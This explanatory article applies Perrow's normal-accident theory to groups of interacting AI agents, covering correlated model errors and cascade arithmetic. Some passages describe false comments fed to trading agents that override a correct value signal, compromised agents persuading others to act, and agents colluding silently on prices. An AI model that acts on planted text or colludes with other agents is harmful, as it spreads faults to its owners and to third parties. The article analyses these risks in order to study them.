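# Normal accidents and tight coupling among interacting AI agents

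## What is a normal accident?

A normal accident, or system accident, happens when several failures interact in a way that the system's designers did not anticipate, and the trouble spreads before the people in charge can understand it. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed the idea after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, first in the article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) and then in the book *Normal Accidents* (1984, enlarged in 1999). He argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them, because of the way their parts connect.

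Perrow was writing about nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft and ships. His argument is now also relevant to AI agents. Companies have begun to use them to trade, make purchases and run software, and the agents increasingly interact with one another. A fault that passes from agent to agent might spread faster than people could notice and stop it. Perrow's theory can help identify which arrangements of agents are vulnerable to this.

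### Three Mile Island

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had two loops of water. Water in the primary loop ran through the reactor core under high pressure and carried heat to the steam generators. There it boiled the water in the secondary loop, and the steam drove a turbine. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a crew was clearing a clogged filter in the secondary loop. A little water (perhaps a cupful, according to a *Book Review* for an Ohio University course) probably leaked into the air lines that worked the filter's valves, and the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped. The same leak had happened at least twice before.

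At first the automatic systems worked. The turbine shut down within two seconds. The primary loop heated up, its pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to release some of it. Eight seconds in, control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction. The core still needed cooling, because radioactive material in the fuel was giving off about 6 per cent as much heat as the chain reaction had.

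Emergency pumps started, but no water reached the steam generators because a valve on each of the two emergency lines was shut, probably since a test two days earlier. A maintenance tag covered one of the two warning lights, and nobody noticed the other. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had dropped enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut.

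The primary loop lost water through that valve for more than two hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains why the staff missed it. The vessel around the core had no water gauge because it was always full in normal operation, so they relied on the level in the pressurizer, a tank partly filled with steam that cushions the pressure in the loop. That level was normally a reliable guide. But the falling pressure let water in the core boil, and the steam bubbles pushed water up into the pressurizer, so its level rose while the core was losing coolant. When emergency pumps started adding about 1,000 gallons a minute, the pressurizer seemed about to overfill. The operators had been trained never to let that happen, because without the cushion of steam a shock in the pipes could break them. They shut down one pump and throttled the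 other.

Another clue was that the drainpipe behind the relief valve was far too hot, at up to 285°F (about 140°C), but the valves there had leaked slightly for a long time and the crew was used to readings near 200°F. About a hundred alarms went off within minutes, too many to be of use. After five o'clock the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water. The operators switched them off to prevent damage, which ended the forced flow through the core. A backup valve was finally closed at 6:22. Perrow, in his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (2001), credits the insight of someone who had just arrived, and adds that over half the core melted. Very little radiation got out. The NRC estimates that the two million people nearby received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, compared with 6 for a chest X-ray.

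Perrow counts four failures: the stopped pumps, the shut valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light. Three had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), published a week after the accident, instead listed six human, design and mechanical failures. Perrow's four were not equally important. Someone opened the shut valves after eight minutes, and investigators later judged that the delay had made no significant difference to the outcome, except that it distracted the operators. The damage came mostly from the combination of a stuck valve, a light that showed the command sent to the valve instead of its position, and a water level that no longer meant what it usually did.

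All four failures happened within thirteen seconds, but the core took most of two hours to go from the first trouble to ruin, so the operators had time to act. They misunderstood the state of the plant, however, and their own actions made things worse. Perrow concluded that "The system caused the accident, not the operators" (p. 12 of the book, quoted in the blog post *High-reliability organizations*).

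### Component failures and system accidents

Perrow assumes that everything fails sooner or later. He groups the things that can fail under the acronym DEPOSE (p. 8): design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and materials, and environment. In a *component failure accident*, one of these fails and the consequences follow a path that people already understand. Perrow describes such failures as predictable, understandable and part of an expected production sequence (p. 328). His standard example is a burst dam. Engineers may be unable to stop it, but the cause of the flooding is clear.

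In a *system accident*, two or more failures, perhaps small ones, interact in a way that the design, procedures and training did not allow for, and the interaction defeats the safeguards. Perrow also calls this a "normal accident". The word "normal" misleads many readers, but he explains on page 5 that it expresses a characteristic of the system and is "not a statement of frequency". In the same sense, it is normal for us to die, though we do it only once. System accidents are rare, and component failure accidents are vastly more common.

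Perrow came to define a normal accident narrowly, as one in which everyone tries very hard to play safe and the system fails anyway (*Getting to Catastrophe*, 2012). He therefore excluded Chernobyl, Fukushima and the chemical disaster at Bhopal, which he attributed to avoidable management failures. Three Mile Island itself fits this definition poorly. Perrow conceded in the encyclopedia article that the people running the plant did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, and the repeated leak in the filter system supports that view. He argued that an accident would have happened eventually even if they had tried, but the accident alone cannot prove this.

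### Interactive complexity

Perrow argues that a system must have two properties to be prone to such accidents. The first, *interactive complexity*, is the degree to which parts of a system affect each other in unplanned, unfamiliar or invisible ways. Its opposite is linear interaction, where one step leads to the next in an order that people expect and can follow. Complexity in this sense has little to do with size or sophistication. Perrow describes making fighter planes as linear, for example, though it is far from simple (p. 78). He adds on the same page that the difference is one of degree, because linear interactions predominate in every system and complex systems only have more of the nonlinear kind.

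*Accidents, Normal* lists signs of complexity. One is *common-mode connections*, where several parts depend on the same thing, so a single cause can make supposedly independent parts fail together (a common-mode failure). Another is *feedback loops*. For example, a chemical plant may use waste heat from a late stage to warm an earlier one, which saves fuel but also lets a disturbance late in the process spread back to the start.

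*Indirect information* was the sign that mattered most at Three Mile Island, and Perrow also finds it in the computers of NORAD, the North American air defence command (p. 287 of the book). NORAD's equipment constantly sent its command posts a test message in the same format as a real attack warning, with a zero for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip changed the zero to a 2. Staff could see what they had told the equipment to send, but they had no screen showing what it did send. They recognised the alarm as false within three minutes because satellites and radar, which did not depend on that chip, showed no missiles.

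Another feature is *limited understanding* of the process itself. Perrow retells the story of a chemical plant (p. 119) where the start-up procedure had operators lower the gas pressure and judge the result by a temperature reading. Over part of the range, the extra gas went unburned into another section of the plant and the reading did not change. The engineers learned this only after the equipment had failed.

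Parts of a system can also affect each other just because they are close together, even if nobody meant to link them. In one example, a tanker on the Mississippi scraped a wreck and was gashed where an oil tank happened to adjoin the pump room (pp. 73–74). Oil seeped into the pump room, warmed and thinned, ran along a shaft into the engine room, evaporated and exploded. A drawing of the ship would not have shown the tank and the engine as connected systems.

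### Tight coupling

*Tight coupling* is the absence of slack between parts, so that what happens in one immediately affects the next. Slack is anything that can absorb a fault before it reaches the next part, such as spare time, stock, capacity or alternatives. Perrow borrowed the term "tight coupling" from mechanics, where it means "no slack or buffer or give between two items" (p. 89, quoted in HiddenCove's *When Accidents Are Normal*).

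On pages 93 to 96 Perrow sets out how to recognise it. In a tightly coupled system:

- processes cannot wait until someone attends to them, as with a chemical reaction that is over almost instantly;
- the steps have to come in a fixed order, and only one method reaches the goal;
- there is little to spare in supplies, equipment or staff;
- substitutes and buffers exist only where designers thought of them in advance.

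People in a loosely coupled system can improvise and often do, while people in a tightly coupled one usually have to rely on what the designers provided. At Three Mile Island, however, the crew kept coolant moving with two pumps that were not designed to cool a core. One failed quickly, but the other ran for days.

Coupling determines whether an unexpected interaction between failures becomes a normal accident. Two failures can interact unexpectedly without producing one if there is enough time to solve the problem before it becomes critical, according to Encyclopedia.com's entry *Normal Accidents*.

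### Perrow's chart

On page 97, Perrow charts interactions, from linear to complex, against coupling, from loose to tight.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | railways, dams, power grids, marine transport | nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | assembly lines, most manufacturing, the post office | universities, research firms, mining |

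A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. A university is also complex, since students, departments and budgets affect one another in ways that administrators cannot trace, but it is loosely coupled because somebody else can teach a course and the university can delay or retract a bad decision. A railway is tightly coupled but simpler. Trains follow one track in a fixed order and cannot steer around an obstacle, so trouble spreads quickly but along a predictable route. On a factory assembly line, a breakdown at one stage will not combine in some unforeseen way with a breakdown at another, and if parts can be stacked between stages, it need not stop the rest of the line immediately.

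The axes have no units, so a system's place on the chart is a judgement that people who know the industry well may dispute. That place can also change. Air traffic control was once more tightly coupled than it is now, but separation rules and narrow routes added slack. Perrow thought that many production processes had started out complex and tightly coupled and that experience had moved them to safer positions on the chart.

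### Why safeguards can add accidents

Engineers usually guard against failure with redundancy, such as a second pump, a backup valve or another alarm. If a pump and its backup each fail on one start in a hundred, and the failures are independent, both fail together on one start in ten thousand. But if the valves on both lines have also been left shut on one start in a thousand, the pair fails about eleven times as often, and a third pump on the same lines would hardly help. This happened at Three Mile Island, where three emergency pumps were running while the valves on both lines were shut.

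Perrow also argues that each safeguard is itself a part, which can fail and can interact with the others. He cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who concluded that common-mode failures result from adding complexity to a design, although engineers often add that complexity to prevent them (p. 73). One American Ranger moon probe arrived with its power supplies drained because a safety device had short-circuited (p. 260). *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) retells another of his examples, the 1966 accident at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. A piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

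These cases show that a safeguard can cause an accident, but showing that safeguards cause more accidents than they prevent would require counting the failures that backups caught. Dulac and his colleagues accept the argument about redundancy but, like other rival theorists of safety, reject Perrow's pessimism, because designers can also simplify a system or loosen its coupling.

### Who should decide in an emergency

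Perrow also argued that complex interactions and tight coupling require conflicting ways of assigning authority. Where interactions are complex, the people closest to the trouble have the best chance of understanding it because they notice the small failures and odd noises, so they need the freedom to depart from the manual. Under tight coupling, one operator's actions change the next operator's situation within moments, and only someone at the top can see the whole system, so operators need to follow orders quickly and without argument.

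A railway can be run with central control and a university with local control, but a nuclear plant would need both at once. In the 1979 accident, operators caused harm by cutting the emergency water, as their training told them to, yet a plant where each operator improvised freely on the cooling system would hardly be safer. Perrow reports that he and his colleagues recognised the need for both kinds of control but "could not find a way to have both" (p. 335). He found that in practice designers and managers tend to favour central control, partly because they like to keep power there. He saw no clear solution short of massive redesign, which would reduce efficiency. For systems that could kill hundreds of people in a single accident, he advised abandoning them, scaling them back sharply, or rebuilding them to be more linear and more loosely coupled.

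### AI agents and agent ecosystems

An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and uses tools to act, for example to place orders or change software. A chatbot that answers a question and stops is not an agent in this sense. The same model becomes an agent when someone gives it a budget, access to a supplier's ordering page and the instruction to keep forty bakeries in flour at the lowest price.

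Suppose the mill that sells the flour also has an agent, which sets prices, accepts orders and buys grain, and a haulage firm uses a third agent to assign its lorries. The bakery's agent misreads a stock figure and orders ten times the usual amount. The mill's agent raises its price and buys more grain. The haulier's agent turns other customers away to make room for the load. Agents buying for rival bakeries see the higher price and order early in case it rises further. Only the bakery's agent has made a mistake, and the rest have done what their owners set them up to do.

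Agents like these form an *agent ecosystem*, a group of many AI agents, often owned by different parties, that affect one another but have no single designer or operator. The bakery can switch off its own agent, but it has no authority over the mill's and may not know that the haulier's exists. Ten agents that one company builds, connects and monitors are different because the company chose the connections and can shut down the whole group.

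## Do groups of AI agents meet Perrow's two conditions?

Groups of AI agents mostly meet Perrow's condition of interactive complexity. Whether they are also tightly coupled depends on what their owners let them do without asking and how soon the results become final. Researchers began applying Perrow's theory to AI before such agents were common, and they disagreed mainly about coupling.

### The first applications to AI

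Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argued that networked AI systems meet both conditions and may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power. Engineers cannot formally prove how a neural network will behave or test it in every situation, and after a failure they often cannot reconstruct the cause. Near misses are also hard to recognise, so operators may get little warning before a serious failure. Maas thought networked AI systems were tightly coupled because those in financial markets or computer networks make and carry out decisions so fast that a human supervisor might notice an error too late to stop it.

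Maas allowed for exceptions. An algorithm that advises courts on sentences may be biased and cause grave harm, but officials act on its advice at their own pace and have some time to notice errors. In healthcare or transport, everyone involved also has an interest in safety and a reason to share lessons. He expected both safeguards to fail under competition, especially in war, where the faster side gains an advantage.

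The court example matters for AI agents because it shows that coupling depends on how an algorithm's output is used, not on the algorithm itself. The same model could be loosely coupled when an official reads its output and tightly coupled when a program acts on it. Maas's evidence came largely from older technology, such as the American Patriot air-defence batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, and from general features of software.

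Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, started from Perrow's work and concluded that a high-risk AI system and the people who run it must together work as a high-reliability organisation, meaning one that runs hazardous technology for long periods with very few accidents. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggested that someone might one day quantify such theories for cases in which many people delegate work to many AI systems. According to the magazine Reason, Alan Chan argued in the 2021 workshop paper *Loss of Control* that AI tends to make the systems it is used in more complex and more tightly coupled.

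Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, observed that automated systems had begun to interact with people and with one another in real time, whereas earlier systems had mostly malfunctioned in isolation. They reviewed 92 entries in a public database of AI incidents. In one, bots made competing edits to Wikipedia because their makers had different goals.

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, added AI to Perrow's chart. They put it on the complex side but judged it not yet tightly coupled, because "Few systems pipe models together". They expected that to change. But in the same essay they describe AI as already fulfilling exactly Perrow's criteria, so their verdict was less settled than the chart suggests.

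Bianchi and colleagues also added two properties to the theory, *availability* and *incompleteness*. Availability means that almost anybody can obtain a model, whereas few organisations can build a reactor, so risky arrangements can arise in many places at once. Incompleteness means that AI systems work only up to a certain level of accuracy even in normal use. A model that is right 99 times in 100 and handles a thousand orders a day will get about ten wrong every day, even when nothing has broken. Perrow had to explain how rare faults come to coincide, but faults are common among AI agents, so how the other agents respond to them matters more.

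Bianchi and colleagues' reason for loose coupling has weakened since 2023, because designers now routinely connect models to one another. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) applied Maas's argument to AI assistants. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, describe systems in which models vote, criticise one another's work or divide a task among many copies. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment design in which 21 agents build portfolios and review one another's work, and another agent acts as chief investment officer. These connections alone do not make the coupling tight, because they can still have plenty of slack.

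### Opaque models without a common designer

People's limited understanding of a system is one of Perrow's signs of complexity, and it fits AI agents. Bianchi and colleagues give the example of machine translation. Older translation programs worked in separate steps, and engineers could check the output of each step before passing it on. A single neural network now does the whole job, so engineers can no longer check it step by step. Bianchi and colleagues also cite the 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. This common kind of evidence is weaker, because complexity in Perrow's sense has little to do with size.

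Even so, an opaque model whose output only goes into one spreadsheet interacts with the rest of the world in a simple way. An opaque part makes a system complex when other parts depend on it in ways nobody has traced. This is likely in an agent ecosystem because nobody designed the whole. In the flour example, orders raise the price and the higher price prompts more orders, a feedback loop that none of the owners set up.

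This goes beyond most of Perrow's own cases. The tanker and the reactor each had designers who could in principle have noticed the missing connection, and a crew with authority over the whole system. Williams and Yampolskiy restate his theory as a trade-off in which decentralisation loosens coupling but adds complexity, while centralisation does the reverse. An agent ecosystem could add complexity without loosening coupling. If separately owned agents accept one another's orders automatically, their owners can't see the whole system and have no extra time to respond.

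### Shared models and shared errors

The best evidence is for common-mode connections. Maas used that term loosely, for failures whose origin is hard to trace, but Perrow meant a single shared cause. Among agents, the obvious candidate for such a cause is a *model monoculture*, in which many agents run on the same or similar models and so tend to err in the same way.

Copies of one model offer very little independence. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports on agents that answered 50 forecasting questions. The errors of agents running on the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 would mean identical errors. The number of independent forecasters to which N such agents are equivalent is

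N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation. For ten agents and ρ = 0.68 that gives 10 / 7.1, or about 1.4. Ten honest agents trading together in a prediction market were right 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for one agent alone. The margin of error was about 5 points, so the other nine agents may not have done any harm, but they added nothing measurable.

Buying models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent expected by chance. On another 12,032 questions, most with ten options, 349 models agreed on 42 per cent of their joint errors, against 13 per cent by chance.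 Sharing a developer raised agreement by only 2 to 7 percentage points. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after controlling for developer and, where known, architecture.

Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers tempt almost anybody, and sometimes the answer marked wrong is right. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all of 37 models had got wrong. On one, every model gave the same answer, and on six others, 36 of the 37 did. The explanation was that the test was flawed.

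Tieman and Markou used a stricter comparison. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question drew models towards the same wrong answer, and counted only the shared errors beyond what this estimate predicted. Pairs scored about 0.14 across ten sets of test questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the most agreement possible. The score was about the same whether or not a pair's answers to other, open-ended questions were close in meaning. The correction may remove too much, because models in general may favour the same wrong answer as a result of learning from much the same text.

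The pairs differed more when Tieman and Markou compared the patterns in their writing by measuring how well a compression program could shorten two models' answers together. The excess of shared errors was 0.17 for pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.09 for those with the least similar, so choosing models with less similar patterns might roughly halve it. But the link was modest (a rank correlation of −0.22 after allowing for ability and similarity of meaning), and Tieman and Markou tested the models without the tools or memory that agents have.

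Programs written by AI agents fail together too. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-launch program and found that the programs tended to fail on the same inputs. In the new experiment, five coding-agent systems using 23 models wrote the program in three programming languages. Ron and colleagues ran a million random inputs through the 48 programs that passed a screening test. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, so a shared instruction can be a common cause of failure even when the models differ.

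Ron and colleagues then let the programs vote in threes. Voting cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. Since the average over all trios was 131, the 5,452 trios that did fail must have failed about 415 times each, which is nearly every time that any two programs failed together. In those trios, at least two programs apparently had the same fault and outvoted the third. A trio therefore gave either full protection or almost none, and its owner would not have known which without testing it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports a related result by Nogueira and colleagues, who gave twelve models 224 programming problems. Majority voting among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

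Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, looked at actions instead of answers. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and set aside the part of each trade that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The remainder of the trades tended to point the same way across models. When N agents act together, the variance of their average remainder is

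(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²,

where σ² is the variance for a single agent and ρ the average correlation between agents. Adding agents shrinks the part that N divides, but ρσ² stays however many agents there are. In the experiment σ² was 0.021 and this floor was about 0.010, so even an unlimited number of agents would have removed only about half of the variance.

The correlation was higher between more capable models, which agrees with what Kim and colleagues found about accuracy. Ross and colleagues drew this conclusion from 21 pairs of only seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the reported significance of the capability effect is probably too strong. Tieman and Markou avoided this problem by resampling whole models. The much larger sample of Kim and colleagues does support the direction of the effect.

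These results concern agents failing at the same time, which is different from a cascade, where one agent's failure causes the next. The two can combine. If the mill's agent runs on the same model as the bakery's, it may accept the tenfold flour order as readily as the bakery's agent placed it, and the two companies would lack a check they thought they had. *The Self Driving Portfolio* raises the same worry about its 21 agents, whose apparent variety could be "a single hidden bet" if they all share a model. Similar agents can still behave differently when their instructions, memory and tools differ, so Tieman and Markou recommend comparing complete configurations. Shared computing infrastructure is another possible common cause. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns that institutions that depend on it may fail together, just as those that depend on one model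 may.

### Plain-language messages

Agents with different owners can interact in ordinary language without an agreed data format. This makes new connections easy to form, but it also means that any text an agent reads may influence what it does.

Ross and colleagues tested this in a simulated market for a single asset. Language-model agents, all using the same model in any given run, traded alongside random buyers and sellers and received a correct signal of the asset's value. As the agents' share of the market grew, the price followed the true value more closely. Similar behaviour helped in this market because the agents agreed on something true.

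The researchers then showed every agent eight comments in every round, all claiming that the value signal was 25 to 30 per cent too high and telling the agents to trade on a lower figure. When the agents made up the whole market, the average pricing error was five to seven times the baseline. Ordinary commentary with mixed opinions did not have this effect. The false comments were a severe test because they amounted to an instruction and reached every agent at once. The experiment shows that shared text can override a correct signal throughout a group, but not how often agents in real use would encounter such text.

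An investigator could follow the plain-language messages between the bakery's agent and the mill's more easily than the operators at Three Mile Island could follow their alarms. But a model can write "order cancelled" while the order still stands in the mill's system. The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island misled the operators in much the same way. Williams and Yampolskiy add that a system that reports only that something has gone wrong is easier to repair than one that gives a misleading explanation.

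### Agents that adapt to one another

Perrow's theory barely covers parts that adjust to each other's behaviour. Unlike valves or pumps, AI agents may change how they act in response to other agents, and harm can result even when each agent works as its owner intended. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, sorts the failures of agent groups into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination, in which agents with compatible goals fail to work together, comes closest to Perrow's accidents, while conflict and collusion arise from the goals themselves.

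Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, regard that work as the closest to their own. They focus on emergent risks, which arise from interactions among agents and could affect a large part of society. They built their taxonomy of these risks from the existing literature and two invented scenarios. In the first, set in an electricity grid, AI trading agents may follow one another and make prices volatile, or keep prices high without agreeing to do so. In the second, set in social welfare, interactions among agents may amount to a system of scoring citizens that nobody set out to build.

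Scenarios can show that a mechanism is conceivable, but not how often it occurs. They also help to show where Perrow's theory stops applying. Silent collusion on prices and the gradual scoring of citizens need neither a failed part nor a fast reaction, so they would not be normal accidents, and more slack between the agents might not prevent them. Herding among trading agents is closer to his theory, because each agent's trade immediately changes the others' situation. Darius and colleagues also describe chaotic market behaviour among agents that differ, so although variety among models should reduce common-mode failures, it does not make a market of agents predictable.

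### Is the coupling tight?

Perrow's main sign of tight coupling is that a process cannot wait until somebody attends to it. An agent with direct access to a payment system can pass on a mistake as soon as it makes one. Bianchi and colleagues give a small example that predates current agents, in which children ordered toys through Amazon's voice assistant Alexa without their parents realising. There was no slack between the spoken request and the purchase, though there was some afterwards, since a parcel takes time to arrive and a parent can usually send it back. Bianchi and colleagues suggest confirmation screens as a way to loosen the coupling of AI systems, and a screen here would have added slack before the purchase went through.

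The tenfold flour order could spread in a similar way. If the mill's agent accepts it and buys grain within a minute, and the haulier's agent reassigns its lorries a minute later, three companies will have acted on the mistake before anybody has read it. But the lorries may not leave until morning, and until then a phone call can undo most of the damage. The same agents would be much more tightly coupled if they were sending payments that couldn't be reversed or deleting files that had no backup.

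Much therefore depends on how often owners let agents act without approval. None of the research described so far measured how many agents in everyday use place orders, make payments or change software unsupervised. Kim and colleagues and Tieman and Markou tested models on questions, Ron and colleagues ran finished programs, and Ross and colleagues simulated a market, while Maas and Bianchi and colleagues reasoned from general features of AI. These studies do not test the assumption that agent ecosystems as a whole are tightly coupled in 2026.

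A single figure for approvals would not be enough in any case, because it also matters which actions people check and how carefully. If they check one action in five at random, a fault that has to pass through four agents will escape every check about 41 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If owners instead check every order above a certain sum, they will stop the tenfold flour order at the first agent but let through any number of small mistakes. Approval may also be a formality. Maas describes how operators come to trust an automated system and authorise even its wrong requests out of habit, as he says happened with the Patriot batteries.

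Another of Perrow's signs of tight coupling is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. Slack depends more on flour stocks, lorries and cash than on AI, but agents could still affect it indirectly. For example, the bakery's agent could easily save money by running down the reserve stock. The owner might see lower costs for months and discover the lost slack only when a delivery failed.

### The case for looser coupling

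Perrow's remaining signs of tight coupling, a fixed order of steps and a single workable method, fit AI agents badly. An agent that cannot reach one supplier can often try another, change its plan or postpone the task. Trading programs with fixed rules have much less of this flexibility, and chemical reactions have none. In these two respects, agent ecosystems look more like universities, which Perrow classed as loosely coupled, than like nuclear plants, which he classed as tightly coupled.

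One agent's flexibility can cause trouble for others, however. If the mill cannot fill the mistaken tenfold order, the bakery's agent may divide it among five mills, and the shortage then reaches the customers of all five. Perrow favours alternative routes like this, and they absorb a fault when the goal is sound, but they can help spread a fault that lies in the goal or in the figures behind it.

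Agents can also ask people for help. Darius and colleagues say an autonomous agent needs to be able to recognise when it should hand control to humans. An agent that does this reliably adds a buffer to the system. But the bakery's agent would have no reason to ask for help after misreading a stock figure, because nothing would look unusual to it.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* raises a broader objection. It argues that AI will transform society over decades, because adoption takes much longer than invention, and that control will stay mainly with people and organisations. If so, dense networks of unsupervised agents will be slow to appear where they could do great harm, and people will have time to add slack as problems come up. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon make most of the economy tightly coupled. The argument is weaker for particular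 markets or computer networks, because a business that earns money from speed has a reason to adopt agents early and remove the approvals that slow them down.

The slowness of AI agents also suggests looser coupling. A language model produces its output piece by piece, and an agent may need many outputs to finish one task, so it often takes seconds or minutes where a trading program needs a small fraction of a second. People have a better chance of stopping a slow agent if somebody is watching. If each agent takes two minutes to act on a mistake, a chain of ten will have passed it on within twenty minutes. That could be enough time for control-room staff on duty all night to step in, but probably not for an office that reads its messages once a day.

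## How fast must a cascade be before nobody can step in?

People can prevent the harm from a spreading fault only if they finish responding before the damage becomes permanent. They have to detect the trouble, understand it, decide what to do and act. The time they have for all this is the *response window*, which runs from the first fault to the point where nobody can prevent or undo the harm any longer. The condition is therefore

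time to detect + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < response window.

Suppose the bakery's agent mistakenly orders ten times the usual flour at 6 p.m. and the lorries leave at 5 a.m. The window for stepping in is eleven hours. Somebody who checks the day's orders at 7 p.m. can cancel this one with a phone call, but somebody who first reads them at 8 a.m. is three hours late, even if the agents were slow. The same fault can have more than one window. The mill might have minutes to recall a payment for grain but days to prevent a regional shortage of flour.

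### A simple model of a cascade

When a failure spreads from agent to agent, two quantities largely determine how much time there is to step in. The *reproduction number*, R, is the average number of additional agents to which one affected agent spreads the failure. The *generation time*, g, is the average time a failure takes to pass from one agent to the next. Epidemiologists use the same two quantities for infectious diseases.

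Start with one faulty agent. In the first round it affects R others, each of them affects R more, and so the second round reaches R² new agents and round n reaches Rⁿ. To find the round that reaches N new agents, set Rⁿ = N and take logarithms, which gives n = ln N / ln R. Each round takes g, so the time needed is

t = g × ln N / ln R.

With R = 1.5 and 2 seconds a round, a cascade reaches 10,000 new agents per round after about 23 rounds (9.21 / 0.405 = 22.7), or 45 seconds. Earlier rounds will have reached about 20,000 others. If a round takes an hour, the same growth takes about 23 hours.

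If R is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the cascade dies out. With R = 0.9, the expected total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 agents, including the first. Responding quickly to such a fault makes little difference.

The time people have to step in grows with the logarithm of the number of agents, N, so a larger ecosystem gives them hardly any extra time. A cascade needs only 11 more rounds to reach a million new agents per round than to reach 10,000, which adds 23 seconds in the fast example. The generation time matters much more, because doubling it doubles the time people have.

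Delay is harmful for the same reason. With R = 1.5, the number of newly affected agents doubles every 1.7 rounds, or every 3.4 seconds in the fast example. To stop the growth, responders have to bring R below 1, which here means blocking more than a third of the transmissions. Even then, more agents will be affected before the cascade ends. If responders cut R to 0.9 when a round has just reached 1,000 new agents, they should expect another 9,000 (1,000 × 0.9 / 0.1). If they cut it to 0.5, they should expect another 1,000.

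### What the model leaves out

The model assumes an endless supply of unaffected agents. In an ecosystem of 10,000 agents, later rounds would increasingly reach agents the fault had already affected, so growth would slow. This *saturation* limits the cascade's final size but gives people little extra time to stop it, because most of the time passes while few agents are affected. After 30 of the 45 seconds in the fast example, the cascade has reached only about 1,300 agents.

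The model also ignores differences between agents, which can make a dangerous network look safe. Suppose 90 agents out of every 100 have two links each and the other ten have 32. The average is five links, and if a fault crosses one link in ten, multiplying the two gives an R of 0.5. But 320 of the 500 link ends belong to the ten busy agents, so a fault travelling along a link usually arrives at one of them. If the links are otherwise random, an agent that catches the fault this way passes it to about two others on average, and the cascade grows.

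Finally, R may change as the agents react. It falls if the mill's agent starts refusing unusually large orders, and rises if the agents of rival bakeries see the price going up and order early. A constant R is most believable in the first few rounds, before the cascade has changed the conditions the other agents act in.

### Thresholds for groups of AI agents

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, deal with some of these gaps. The two economists work at the US Federal Reserve, though the paper is preliminary and the views are their own. They begin with *percolation* theory, which originally described how liquid seeps through a porous material. Each agent has c links on average, and a fault crosses each link with probability q. The product β = cq is the reproduction number under another name. If β is below 1, a cascade stays small however many agents there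 are. Above 1, it can reach a share S of all the agents, where

S = 1 − e^(−βS).

An agent escapes the fault only if none of its links transmits it. If the cascade ends with a share S of the agents faulty, an average of βS links transmit the fault to any one agent, and the chance that none do is e^(−βS). That chance equals the share of agents that escape, so S = 1 − e^(−βS). For β = 1.5, this gives S = 0.58, so the cascade stops after reaching 58 per cent of the agents.

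S is also the chance that a fault in a randomly chosen agent starts a large cascade, so with β = 1.5 about 42 per cent of faults die out early by luck. An ecosystem above the threshold could therefore survive several faults, and its owners might take that as evidence of safety. The equation is exact only for a very large number of agents linked at random, so it is a rough guide for small or uneven groups.

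When agents exchange plain-language messages, a compromised agent can also spread a fault by persuading others to act. Let c′ be the average number of agents that an agent can send text to, and p the chance that a recipient complies. The combined reproduction number is then cq + c′p. If cq is 0.8 and c′p is 0.4, the total is 1.2, and a cascade could reach about 31 per cent of the agents. An owner who examined only the technical links would find 0.8 and might conclude that no large cascade was possible.

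Adding the two terms assumes that a persuaded agent can pass the fault on by both routes. If it can pass on only the message, one term has to exceed 1 by itself, and the example above would be safe. Nagaraj and Lee recommend the sum as the cautious choice. They think it usually fits where agents share a workspace, because the harmful action there is often a piece of writing that other agents will read.

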